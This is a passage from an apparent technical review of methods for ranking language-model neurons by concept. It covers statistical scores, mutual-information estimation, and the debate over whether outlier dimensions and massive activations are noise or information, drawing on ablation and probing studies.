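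The last column is only indirect evidence about neuron ranking, because it pools many neurons and concepts. The chance level of average precision varies by concept, which may partly explain its low result but would not matter when ranking neurons for a single concept. The data may also include few massive activations, which are the main reason to avoid Pearson correlation in a transformer's residual stream.

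A good rank-based score doesn't show that the model uses a neuron. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) chose sets of latents in four combinations of model and autoencoder. Switching off sets chosen by rank tests or by correlation had a smaller average effect on the output than switching off sets chosen by a gradient-based estimate of that effect.

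### Mutual information

Mutual information doesn't depend on a neuron's scale, and it can detect responses that have no single direction. Suppose the classes are balanced and a gated MLP neuron's activation is 3 on half of the positive tokens, −3 on the other half, and zero on all negative tokens. Its correlation with the label is zero and its AUROC is 0.5, but its mutual information with the label is 1 bit, the maximum, because the activation determines the label.

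Mutual information is difficult to estimate from a finite sample. The simplest method sorts the activations into bins and measures how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about the label. With bins of equal width, one extreme value can make the estimate far too low. If 1,000 ordinary values lie between −4 and 4 and one more value is 1,000, eight equal bins are each about 125 wide, so all the ordinary values fall into the same bin. For a good detector with class means two standard deviations apart, the estimate drops to about 0.001 bits, compared with a true value of 0.49.

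Quantile bins, which each hold the same number of tokens, avoid this. Eight of them give about 0.48 bits for the same neuron, with or without the spike. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) uses eight quantile bins to score coordinates of attention-head outputs. It compares the resulting ranking with one based on how much the probability of the correct answer drops when each coordinate is set to zero.

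Ties are a problem here too, because if a latent is zero on 97.5% of tokens, all the boundaries between eight quantile bins are zero. Depending on the code, every token may end up in one bin, which gives an estimate of zero, or the zeros may be spread over several bins by their order in the file. Giving zero its own bin solves this. With balanced classes, the estimate is then 0.025 bits for the latent that fires on 5% of positives and 0.016 bits for the bell-shaped neuron from the comparison above.

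Binned estimates are also too high on average. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* notes that this kind of bias can be large when there are many categories.

For an unrelated neuron, the error the paper warns about averages about $(B-1)/(2n\ln 2)$ bits, where $B$ is the number of occupied bins and $n$ is the number of tokens. With eight occupied bins, this is 0.005 bits on 1,000 tokens and 0.025 bits on 200, as much as the latent's true value. The error for a latent with only two occupied bins is a seventh as large, so on small samples the bias favours neurons that vary on every token.

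Nearest-neighbour estimators don't need bins. For each token, they find the distance to the $k$-th nearest activation with the same label, then count how many tokens with either label lie within that distance. If few of those tokens have the other label, the activation is informative in that range. A single activation of 1,000 has little effect on the estimate beyond counting as one token. As *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) explains, such methods don't need to estimate a probability density first.

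When a latent is mostly zero, the distance to the nearest neighbours is often zero, and an estimator designed for continuous values can fail. *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* (2017) treats zero distances as a separate case, so its estimator is a better choice for latents.

*Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars* (2019) notes that no estimator is unbiased for all continuous variables. One check is to shuffle the labels, which makes the true mutual information zero, and see whether the estimate is close to zero. According to the paper, this check may fail when both variables are projections of very high-dimensional data. The check also covers only the case of no relationship, so a researcher should repeat the estimate with different values of $k$ and different sample sizes.

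### Evidence from gene expression

Geneticists have compared rank tests with model-based tests on data that contain outliers. For normally distributed data, the rank-sum test needs only about 5% more observations than a t-test to detect a small difference. With heavy-tailed data, it can need far fewer than the t-test. Researchers disagree about how much this helps with real data.

*Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods* examined DESeq2 and edgeR, two widely used programs that assume gene counts follow a negative binomial distribution. When the researchers shuffled which samples belonged to which group, the programs still reported many genes as differing between groups. Genes flagged in at least 20% of the shuffled datasets fitted the assumed distribution worse than genes flagged in at most 0.1%. The researchers recommended the rank-sum test for large samples.

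Two replies disputed that recommendation. *Winsorization greatly reduces false positives by popular differential expression methods* argues that outliers are the main reason for the poor fit, so researchers can clip them and keep using the original programs. *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations* reports that the rank-sum test also exceeded its target rate of false discoveries when given the same data as the other methods. It attributes this to real differences that remained in the shuffled data because of how the original researchers had handled normalization.

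The original team answered in *Response to "Neglecting normalization impact in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulation"* with simulated counts based on 376 and 386 heart-tissue samples. The counts followed the assumptions of DESeq2 and edgeR, but both programs still exceeded their target false discovery rates, with or without clipping at the 93rd, 95th or 97th percentile. Because the simulated data had no outliers, this result can't show that ranks protect against them.

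The dispute therefore doesn't reliably show how much ranks help. It also concerns how often a test finds a difference that isn't there, whereas a neuron ranking depends on the order of the scores. The objection about normalization does apply to neurons, because rank-based and mean-based scores are comparable only if they come from activations processed in the same way.

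## Whether an outlier dimension is noise or information

Standardized and rank-based scores stop an outlier dimension from ranking highly just because its activations are large, but some outlier dimensions rank highly anyway. A researcher then has to decide whether to believe the score. Ablation experiments, which disable part of a model and measure what changes, seem to give conflicting answers. Disabling two of BERT-base's 768 coordinates badly damages the model, but in GPT-2 and XLNet, disabling the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity hardly changes the predictions.

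### When a high score is an artifact

A neuron's high score for a concept is an artifact if the neuron also scores high for unrelated labels, or if the high score disappears when the researcher holds scale, position and word frequency fixed.

The first condition concerns sampling noise. In the earlier example with 100 tokens per class, an irrelevant high-variance coordinate scored about 4.5 on average, so a past-tense score of 4.5 would not be evidence that a coordinate with the same variance responds to the past tense.

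Checking the second condition means comparing similar tokens. Suppose a researcher sorts the tokens into groups by position and frequency. Let $\pi_{1g}$ be the share of all positive tokens that fall in group $g$, and $\pi_{0g}$ the share of all negative tokens that do. Let $m_{1g}$ and $m_{0g}$ be the neuron's average activations on the positive and negative tokens in that group. Then

$$D = \sum_g \pi_{1g}\,(m_{1g} - m_{0g}) \;+\; \sum_g (\pi_{1g} - \pi_{0g})\,m_{0g} .$$

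The first sum compares positive and negative tokens within the same group. The second sum arises only because the two classes contain the groups in different proportions. The researcher divides the first sum by the neuron's standard deviation to hold scale fixed as well.

For example, suppose 80% of the positive tokens but only 40% of the negative ones are common words, and a coordinate averages 30 on common words and 10 on rare ones, regardless of label. Its class means are 26 and 18, so its mean difference is 8. The first sum is zero, so the whole difference comes from word frequency. If the coordinate were also 3 higher on every positive token, the mean difference would be 11, and only 3 of that would remain after the comparison.

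The definition applies to a neuron's score for one concept, not to the neuron itself. This coordinate's score is an artifact if the label is the past tense, but it would be a correct answer for a researcher looking for neurons that track word frequency.

A neuron may also matter to the model without carrying information about the concept. The table shows how three kinds of neuron should behave when a researcher compares matched tokens or changes the neurons' activations.

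| What the neuron does | Score among matched tokens | Fixing it at its mean | Setting it to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carries the concept | High | Hurts tasks that depend on the concept, if the model uses the neuron | The same, plus any harm from losing the mean |
| Carries a correlate, such as frequency | Low | Hurts tasks that depend on the correlate, if the model uses it | The same, plus any harm from losing the mean |
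| Supplies a constant that the model needs | Low | Little effect | Can damage every task |

One coordinate can do more than one of these things.

### Evidence that models need outlier dimensions

*BERT Busters* tested BERT-base on MNLI, a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. After fine-tuning the model, the researchers set the normalization gains and offsets of coordinates 308 and 381 to zero in all 12 layers, which changed 48 parameters out of 110 million. Puccetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with five fine-tuned copies of the model.

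| Coordinates disabled | MNLI accuracy, original experiment | MNLI accuracy, replication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.1% | 84.5% |
| Two random ones | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| 308 | 81.9% | 81.4% |
| 381 | 70.4% | 73.2% |
| 308 and 381 | 56.2% | 58.4% |

Removing both outlier dimensions lowers performance by 26 to 28 percentage points, while removing two random coordinates does not lower it. Word prediction also suffers. In RoBERTa, disabling two outlier dimensions raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85, and disabling random ones raised it only to 2.00.

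However, when *BERT Busters* disabled both coordinates before fine-tuning, MNLI accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. The rest of the network could learn the task almost as well without them, so although the fine-tuned model relied on these two coordinates, it could have gotten the information it needed elsewhere.

The damage also depends on the task. Disabling 308 lowered the score by 23.4 points on a test of sentence similarity and by only 2.2 on a test of grammatical acceptability. Disabling 381 lowered those scores by 4.4 and 22.2 points. Puccetti and colleagues found that the outlier dimensions also affect how BERT distributes its attention, since the strong attention to special tokens and punctuation disappeared when both were disabled. Losing that attention can lower a task score even if neither dimension carries any grammatical information, so these results don't establish that 381 is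 a grammar neuron.

The same problem affects *Less is MoE* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which ranked the 1.35 million MLP neurons in the experts of Qwen1.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, by Fisher score. This score is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to a neuron's weights, calculated here on 128 school-level maths problems. Setting the top 12 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on such problems from 35.9% to 0.8%, while accuracy on tests of factual knowledge fell only from 59.8% to 56.7%.

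The 12 neurons may not be specific to maths, although this looks like strong evidence that they are. Their average activations were 7 to 450 times the median, and masking them reduced attention to the start token by about 70% in the middle layers. He, Zou and colleagues conclude that the model lost its attention sink. They suggest that this ruins answers that require many steps of generated text, but not answers to multiple-choice questions about facts, which need only one token. If so, the neurons support long outputs in general, which would explain why accuracy on code also fell, from 28.6% to 10.7%.

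The Fisher score is also higher for neurons with large activations. The gradient for the weight from neuron $j$ to residual-stream coordinate $k$ is $a_j\,\delta_k$, where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation and $\delta_k$ is the gradient at that coordinate. The squared gradient is proportional to $a_j^2$, so with the same $\delta$, an activation 450 times larger makes this part of the score about 200,000 times larger. It is unsurprising, then, that the top neurons are activation outliers, but the masking experiment shows separately that the model depends on them.

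### How a coordinate can matter without carrying content

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that outlier dimensions mostly serve to rescale the other coordinates through the shared divisor in RMSNorm. The learned gain can then suppress the outlier itself. The paper reports gains as low as 0.006 for these coordinates, compared with an average of about 1.

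In the earlier example, the spike of 1,000 accounts for 99.6% of the vector's squared length. A gain of 0.006 reduces that share to less than 1%, but the other coordinates stay about 16 times smaller than they would have been without the spike.

Qiu and colleagues tested this by training models with 2 billion parameters and clipping their residual streams. When they capped activations at 100, training failed. A cap of 1,000 raised the final loss from 1.964 to 1.970. But when they added learned gates to the attention layers and after each normalization, the largest activation fell from 6,000 to 430 and the loss fell to 1.951. The models seem to need some way to rescale their vectors, but it doesn't have to be an outlier.

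They also note that these coordinates are large regardless of the input, which suggests that they don't carry information about particular inputs. This is weaker evidence than the training experiments, because a coordinate that is always near 180 can still be slightly higher on past-tense verbs.

In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) asks whether massive activations are an "artifact" in another sense, a by-product of the architecture that the model doesn't need. He trained small models with two residual streams, one for intermediate work and a protected one from which the model produces its output. An outlier concentrated on the first token still formed in the protected stream, which Vemula takes as evidence that the model needs it. But another of his models, which normalized the vectors that attention compares, had much weaker outliers and predicted text about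 equally well. Even if massive activations are necessary, a coordinate's score for an unrelated concept can still be an artifact in the sense used for ranking.

### Information about tasks and word frequency

Other experiments show that outlier dimensions can carry information that varies between inputs. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight models on five yes-or-no tasks, including judging whether a film review was positive. They then classified new examples using only each model's highest-variance coordinate and a threshold chosen from the training data.

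| Model | Average accuracy, full model | Average accuracy, one coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% |

Averaged across tasks, one coordinate in GPT-2 was almost as good as the whole model, but results varied widely between tasks. In Pythia-410M, one coordinate matched the full model's 91.4% on one task but scored 47.7% on another, no better than guessing.

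Variance and accuracy were also strongly correlated across coordinates. This may be partly because a coordinate's overall variance includes the separation between the classes. If fine-tuning moves two balanced classes 6 units apart on a coordinate whose standard deviation within each class is 1, its overall variance rises from 1 to 10. The coordinate can then qualify as an outlier dimension because it separates the classes well. This can't fully explain the correlation in GPT-2, whose three largest outlier dimensions were the same before and after fine-tuning.

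These results apply to models trained on the same labels that the coordinate predicts, so they don't show that an outlier dimension in an untuned model carries information about the past tense or any other concept.

Macocco and colleagues studied models that had not been fine-tuned and found that last-layer outlier dimensions help to predict common words. Setting Pythia-12b's 36 outlier dimensions to zero reduced next-word accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%. The model also predicted more distinct tokens, 11,116 instead of 7,504, because it predicted common words less often. When the researchers instead set all the other dimensions to zero, the model predicted only 195 distinct tokens, and "the" accounted for 15,272 of its 50,000 predictions.

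The loss of accuracy was 17.7 points in Qwen-14b but only 0.4 in Gemma-9b and 0.2 in OPT-13b. In OPT-13b, the outlier dimensions' contributions to the score of the token they favour add up to almost zero, so they may cancel out.

Puccetti and colleagues observed the opposite in BERT, which predicted common words more often after they disabled its outlier dimensions. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the teams used different types of model and identified outliers differently. BERT fills in masked words using the text on both sides, while the newer models predict the next word. The experiments also disabled dimensions in different layers. Disabling a dimension throughout BERT affects every later computation, while disabling one in the last layer affects only the output.

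### Outlier dimensions that hardly affect predictions

Timkey and van Schijndel compared a coordinate's effect on cosine similarity with its effect on the model's output. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in one of the last four layers and measured how much the output probabilities changed over 10,000 predictions. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity, which they call rogue dimensions, changed the predictions very little. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Rogue dimensions often had more effect than ordinary ones, but far less than their share of the similarity would suggest.

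A last-layer coordinate can be very large and still not affect the model's predictions if its output weight is the same for every token. A coordinate with value $x$ adds $U_v\,x$ to the score of token $v$, where $U_v$ is the token's weight for that coordinate. The softmax function converts scores into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change its result. If $U_v$ is the same for all tokens, changing $x$ from 180 to zero therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. The weights would have to be very similar, because at $x = 180$ a difference of 0.01 between two tokens' weights shifts their relative log-odds by 1.8.

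A neuron can be informative even if the model's output doesn't depend on it. If its value differs between past-tense and present-tense verbs, for example, a probe can use the difference to tell them apart. A ranking score measures this information, while an ablation tests only whether the model uses the neuron.

### Why the ablation results differ

The choice of coordinates explains part of the conflict. Timkey and van Schijndel selected coordinates by their share of cosine similarity. For XLNet, *BERT Busters* selected the coordinates that did the most damage when disabled. Disabling two of them together raised the loss from 5.2 to 8.4. Puccetti and colleagues count a coordinate as an outlier dimension only if removing it hurts MNLI accuracy at least five times as much as usual, so their outlier dimensions matter by definition.

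The effect of disabling outlier dimensions also depends on which layers are changed and how many coordinates are disabled. *BERT Busters* disabled coordinates in every layer, so later layers could not restore them. In BERT, coordinate 381 matters most in layers 4 to 6, layers that Timkey and van Schijndel did not test. In a larger GPT-2, disabling one coordinate in every layer raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, which is close to Timkey and van Schijndel's result for the small version. Disabling six at once increased perplexity by a factor of more than 300.

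The replacement value in an ablation may matter even more. Setting a coordinate with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ to zero causes a root-mean-square change of $\sqrt{\mu^2 + s^2}$, while setting it to its mean causes a change of only $s$. Both remove all the information the coordinate carries about the input. For the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B, the change is 18 times larger with zero than with the mean. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) describes two sources of harm from an ablation, lost information and activations outside the range that later layers normally receive.

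Sun and colleagues set four massive activations to zero in one layer of LLaMA2-7B, which reduced average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their means instead gave 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did not reduce accuracy. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* repeated the test on more models and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

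| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Setting massive activations to zero causes anywhere from negligible to total harm, and the paper found no reliable way to predict how much. Replacing them with their means causes almost no harm in any of these models. The small variations in a massive activation therefore hardly affect predictions, and a high score that depends on them is weak evidence of what the model does with the concept. But this test replaced only the extreme values, so the same coordinate may still carry useful information on ordinary tokens.

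*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two replacement values for units selected by their response to grammatical errors. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where average activations are close to zero, the accuracy losses from the two values had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. The choice of value therefore matters much more for outlier dimensions, which often have large means, than for most neurons.

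The ablations of outlier dimensions in BERT, XLNet and the last layers of newer models all set the dimensions to zero. This shows how much a model depends on these dimensions, but doesn't separate dependence on their means from dependence on their variation. Repeating the ablations with each dimension fixed at its mean would show how much the variation matters.

### Punctuation, frequent words and the past tense

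The definition can be applied to the label "is punctuation", which rogue dimensions often track. If full stops make up 40% of the punctuation, a coordinate that is high on every full stop and constant on all other tokens has an AUROC of 0.70 for this label.

Full stops are also among the most frequent tokens, so the researcher should compare them with equally common words, such as "the" and "of". If the coordinate has normal values on those words, frequency doesn't explain the score. Position still might explain it, because some models have massive activations only on the first full stop. If the coordinate's values are also normal on later full stops, it marks an attention sink and its score is an artifact. If they are high on all full stops, the coordinate does respond to full stops, but the label is too broad. Comparing semicolons and brackets with equally rare words would show whether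 it responds to punctuation in general.

The definition needs an exception for the label "is a frequent word". If a researcher holds frequency fixed, each group contains only positive or only negative tokens, and there is nothing to compare. Because frequency defines this concept, it can't also be a distortion, and the researcher should hold only scale and position fixed. An outlier dimension that still scores highly is what the ranking was meant to find, so it shouldn't be removed.

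The researcher also has to specify which word's frequency the label describes. BERT's outlier dimensions track the frequency of the current word, while those in the last layer of newer models track that of the predicted next word. A rare surname followed by a comma is a negative example if the label describes the current word, but a positive one if it describes the next word.

Position and frequency could both distort the ranking for "is past tense". Very common verbs such as "was" and "had" may be more frequent than the present-tense verbs in the dataset, and past-tense text may come from stories or biographies with different sentence lengths. The researcher can hold the word's own frequency constant by comparing past and present uses of "put", "cut" and "read", which are spelled the same in both tenses. In the last layer, the researcher should also match the frequency of the predicted next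 word.

A coordinate that passes this comparison responds to something in the context, which could be tense, or a date or another past-tense verb earlier in the sentence. The ablation studies do little to show which. Puccetti and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT's outlier parameters were particularly relevant to several linguistic probing tasks, but a parameter that affects attention throughout the model could matter to many such tasks without encoding tense.

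### Deleting outlier dimensions before ranking

Deleting a coordinate from the list of candidates doesn't disable it in the model, which still runs normally. The scores of the other neurons don't change either, because each score uses only one neuron's values. The only effect is to free a place near the top of the ranking. With standardized or rank-based scores, scale gives the coordinate no advantage, so there is little reason to delete it in advance.

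Deleting an outlier dimension is easier to justify when the method depends on scale, as with a raw mean-difference ranking or a probe with a strong penalty on its weights. Deletion is then reasonable if the concept is unrelated to position, punctuation or frequency, and if the dimension's score disappears when matched tokens from the same model and layer are compared. Large size alone doesn't justify deletion, especially in a fine-tuned model. In GPT-2, a rule that deleted the highest-variance dimension would have removed one that could classify with 79.7% average accuracy by itself.

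A researcher who wants to find neurons that the model uses can also fix the coordinate at its mean and measure performance on the concept. If performance doesn't change, the researcher can justify excluding the coordinate, although other neurons may be compensating for its loss. The same result doesn't justify excluding it from a search for any neuron that reveals the concept.

For massive activations, dropping the affected tokens is usually better than dropping the coordinate, because it preserves any information the coordinate carries on the other tokens.

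Any deletion rule also depends on a threshold. Rudman and colleagues call a coordinate an outlier dimension if its variance is at least five times the average. Suppose one of 768 coordinates has a variance of 3,500, close to the largest they found in GPT-2, another has a variance of 20, and the rest have a variance of 1. The average is then about 5.6 and the threshold about 28, so only the first coordinate is an outlier. If the researcher deletes it and applies the rule again, the threshold falls to about 5 and the second coordinate is deleted too. The effect of very large variances on the threshold may be one reason they counted only 8 outlier dimensions in GPT-2 but 62 in BERT.

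Clipping outlier dimensions is milder than deleting them. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), which measures how variance is spread over directions, limits the five highest-variance coordinates to three standard deviations from their means. Those five account for about 19% of the total variance on average, ranging from 4% to 31% across models. But if a coordinate's values follow a bell curve, this limit reduces its variance by only about 0.5%, so a coordinate that is large on most tokens keeps nearly all of its advantage in a raw ranking.

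When the tests don't show whether the outlier dimensions are noise or information, a researcher can rank the neurons with and without them and publish both lists, along with the deletion rule and the score of every deleted coordinate. Readers studying a different concept can then check whether the rule removed a neuron they need.

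## What comparisons of neuron rankings have shown

Three studies compare the raw mean difference with other ways of ranking neurons in language models. None was designed to measure the effect of scale, and each judged the rankings by a different standard: how well a probe performs on the selected neurons, how the model's output changes when those neurons are changed, or how much the rankings agree with each other.

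### Sparse probes on MLP neurons

Gurnee and colleagues provide the closest comparison of a raw score with a standardized one, because their F-statistic ranks neurons in the same order as the absolute correlation. They used each method to select one to eight MLP neurons, trained a classifier on them, and measured its F1 score on held-out data. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive examples that the classifier finds. The table gives average scores across seven Pythia models and more than 100 concepts, using the best layer for each combination.

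| Selection method | 1 neuron | 2 neurons | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | Runtime in seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Weights of a regularized probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
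| Optimal search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The raw and standardized scores never differ by more than 0.001. If ranking by the raw score had selected a neuron no better than a random one for 1% of the combinations, its one-neuron average would have fallen by about 0.003, unless it did better on the others. Scale therefore seems to matter little for MLP neurons in these models. The experiment didn't include residual-stream coordinates, whose scales can differ much more.

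However, the F-statistic could choose only from neurons that already had large mean differences. Before every experiment, Gurnee and colleagues saved computing time by keeping only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences in each layer. This step could have removed the best detector in a layer if its activations were small, and no method could then have selected it.

The next table shows how strict the filter would be in a simple case. Most neurons have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and their class differences follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. One neuron has a within-class standard deviation of only 0.05. The last column gives the AUROC this neuron would need to stay in the top 1,024.

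| Pythia model | MLP neurons per layer | Share kept | AUROC the small-scale neuron needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70M | 2,048 | 1/2 | 0.83 |
| 160M | 3,072 | 1/3 | 0.91 |
| 410M | 4,096 | 1/4 | 0.95 |
| 1B and 1.4B | 8,192 | 1/8 | 0.985 |
| 2.8B | 10,240 | 1/10 | 0.99 |
| 6.9B | 16,384 | 1/16 | 0.996 |

In the largest model, an ordinary neuron would need an AUROC of only 0.55. The filter may also have inflated the random baseline, because the description of the procedure suggests that the random neurons came from the same 1,024, which were already better than average.

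The optimal search is inconclusive because it considered only the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences, and because its classifier had an L2 penalty, which disadvantages neurons with small activations. Gurnee and colleagues often had to set this penalty fairly high to make the search finish faster. They suggest using a fast score to find promising neurons and an optimal method to verify them, but the second step can't recover a neuron that the first has discarded. The F-statistic takes almost no longer to compute than the mean difference, so a researcher could repeat the comparison on every neuron in a layer with little computation.

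Another of their experiments gives some independent support for the raw score. For compound words such as "social security", they multiplied a layer's activations by a random matrix, so that each coordinate became a mixture of all the neurons. They took the 100 coordinates with the largest mean differences, before and after mixing, and compared the F1 scores of the best 50. The original neurons scored higher than the mixtures, on average over five random matrices. Mixtures of thousands of neurons usually have similar spreads, so scale should hardly affect their ranking. If scale had badly distorted the ranking of the original neurons, they would probably not have scored higher than the mixtures. A standardized score might still have found better neurons.

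### Probing and interventions on residual-stream coordinates

Antverg and Belinkov ranked residual-stream coordinates, where differences in scale should matter more. They compared their raw ranking, Probeless, with two classifier-based rankings. One orders coordinates by the absolute weights of a linear classifier. The other models each class as a Gaussian and repeatedly adds the coordinate that most improves the classifier's performance. They tested all three in M-BERT on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer.

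They also tested each classifier with the other rankings, a random ranking, and all the rankings in reverse. In some cases, one classifier was more accurate with a reversed ranking than the other was with its own best ranking. Probe accuracy therefore depends on the classifier as well as the neurons, so a fair comparison must use the same classifier for every ranking.

On that basis, Probeless did reasonably well but usually trailed the other two. With 10 neurons, the linear classifier was significantly more accurate with the bell-curve ranking than with Probeless. Scale barely affects the bell-curve ranking, because its classifier estimates each coordinate's variance as well as its mean. But this ranking also accounts for the coordinates already selected and can avoid redundant ones, so its advantage may have nothing to do with scale.

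Probeless did better when Antverg and Belinkov changed the selected coordinates and observed the model's predictions. To change an attribute from value $z$ to value $z'$, such as from singular to plural, they replaced each selected coordinate $h_j$ with

$$h_j' = h_j + \alpha_j\,\big(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\big),$$

where $q_j(z)$ is the coordinate's average for words with value $z$. The coefficient $\alpha_j$ falls from 8 for the highest-ranked coordinate to 0 for the lowest. A prediction counted as a success if the model produced the same word with a different value of the attribute. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" was a success, but changing it to "make" or "prepared" was not.

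They recorded the success rate at the point where changing more coordinates stopped helping. The table shows the number of settings in which Probeless or the classifier-weight ranking had the higher rate, based on figures published to two decimals. XLM-R is another multilingual model, and the last row covers separate models for English, Spanish and French.

| Model | Probeless higher | Classifier weights higher | Equal |
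| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-BERT | 19 | 5 | 0 |
| XLM-R | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Single-language models | 13 | 8 | 3 |

Probeless has a clear lead only in M-BERT. The result also depends on the attribute. For English tense, the classifier weights did better in all nine settings.

The intervention favours Probeless because it moves each coordinate in proportion to its mean difference. Suppose two coordinates have mean differences of 4 and 1, and the coefficients for first and second place are 8 and 4. Probeless ranks the coordinate with the larger difference first, so the coordinates move by 32 and 4, a total distance of about 32. The opposite order moves them by 16 and 8, for a total of about 18. For an attribute with two values, no ranking can move the vector further than Probeless with the same coefficients and number of coordinates. A larger displacement will often change more predictions, whether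 or not the ranking has found the coordinates that matter most.

Setting coordinates to zero avoids this built-in advantage, and the rankings hardly differed in that test. But the test may have been too weak to separate them. In most settings, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without affecting the predictions. For Spanish gender in layer 2, zeroing the top 50 Probeless coordinates produced no successes, while moving them succeeded in 37% of predictions.

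A fairer test would move the vector by the same distance for every ranking. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) did this with sparse-autoencoder latents in an image generator, but only for the concept "cat". Choosing latents by absolute mean difference met the paper's strict criterion in 2 of 48 trials, while the best of the five methods met it in 21.

### Overlap between languages

In layer 7 of M-BERT, 70 of the top 100 Probeless coordinates for grammatical number in Spanish are also in the top 100 for French. Two random lists of 100 from 768 coordinates would share about 13. Antverg and Belinkov expected the same coordinates to matter in several languages, and they suggest that the bell-curve ranking's inconsistency across languages may be a weakness.

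Shared scale could explain part of the overlap. A few outlier dimensions would not be enough, since 10 coordinates that appear in both lists would raise the expected overlap only from 13 to about 21. Differences in spread across many coordinates would have a larger effect. Even if the class differences, measured in each coordinate's own standard deviations, were unrelated between the two languages, the raw lists would share about 39 coordinates if a quarter of all coordinates had three times the standard deviation of the rest. They would share about 57 if a tenth had ten times the standard deviation of the rest.

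The overlaps between other attributes give mixed evidence. If the rankings all favor high-variance coordinates, the overlap should be above chance for every pair of attributes, even unrelated ones. In M-BERT, some pairs fall below chance, which suggests that scale doesn't dominate the ranking there. No pair does in XLM-R, which Antverg and Belinkov take as a sign that some coordinates encode several attributes and many of the others are redundant, but large differences in the coordinates' spread would produce the same pattern. Dividing each score by the coordinate's standard deviation and recalculating the overlaps would help distinguish the two explanations.

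### Why agreement between methods can mislead

Researchers rarely know which neurons a correct ranking should contain, so Fan and colleagues judged each method by its agreement with the others. They measured the overlap between two lists of top neurons by dividing the number of neurons in both lists by the number in at least one, then averaged each method's overlap with all the other methods. A second measure, NeuronVote, compares each list with a combined ranking in which neurons near the top of several lists count for more.

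The table gives their results for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of tokens on which a neuron's value is above a threshold and the concept is present, divided by the number on which at least one of these is true. If the threshold is a percentile of each neuron's own values, IoU doesn't depend on scale.

| Method | Depends on scale | Average overlap | NeuronVote |
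| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probeless | Yes | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic-net probe | Yes | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| L1 probe | Yes | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| L2 probe | Yes | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | No, with each neuron's own percentile | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Bell-curve classifier | Hardly | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | No | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that Probeless is the most consistent method. But four of the six methods depend on activation scale, and the other two have the lowest average overlap. A shared bias toward neurons with large-scale activations could produce this pattern.

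For example, suppose four scale-dependent methods all put the same five irrelevant high-variance coordinates in their top 10, and the two better methods both put the same five good detectors in theirs. The lists share nothing else. Any two methods in the same group have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33, while methods from different groups have none. Averaged over the other five methods, the overlap is 0.20 for each scale-dependent method and 0.07 for each of the better ones.

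Fan and colleagues acknowledge that if most of the methods are similar, they could form a "lobby" and skew the result. They recommend including many different methods and checking the overlap between each pair. These steps can reveal a group of methods that agree, but not whether they are right.

The same problem affects their test of MeanSelect, which divides a neuron's mean difference by the range of its values on tokens with the concept. This removes the effect of scale, but a single extreme token can determine the range. A neuron with a mean difference of 2 and values from −3 to 3 scores 0.33. One spike of 1,000 among 10,000 tokens with the concept would raise the mean difference by 0.1 but reduce the score to 0.002.

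MeanSelect scored lower than Probeless on NeuronVote in every model and layer for which the main results give figures, although the two methods' scores may be based on slightly different sets of comparison methods.

| Model | Layer | Probeless | MeanSelect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 1 | 0.497 | 0.464 |
| BERT | 6 | 0.550 | 0.476 |
| BERT | 12 | 0.515 | 0.402 |
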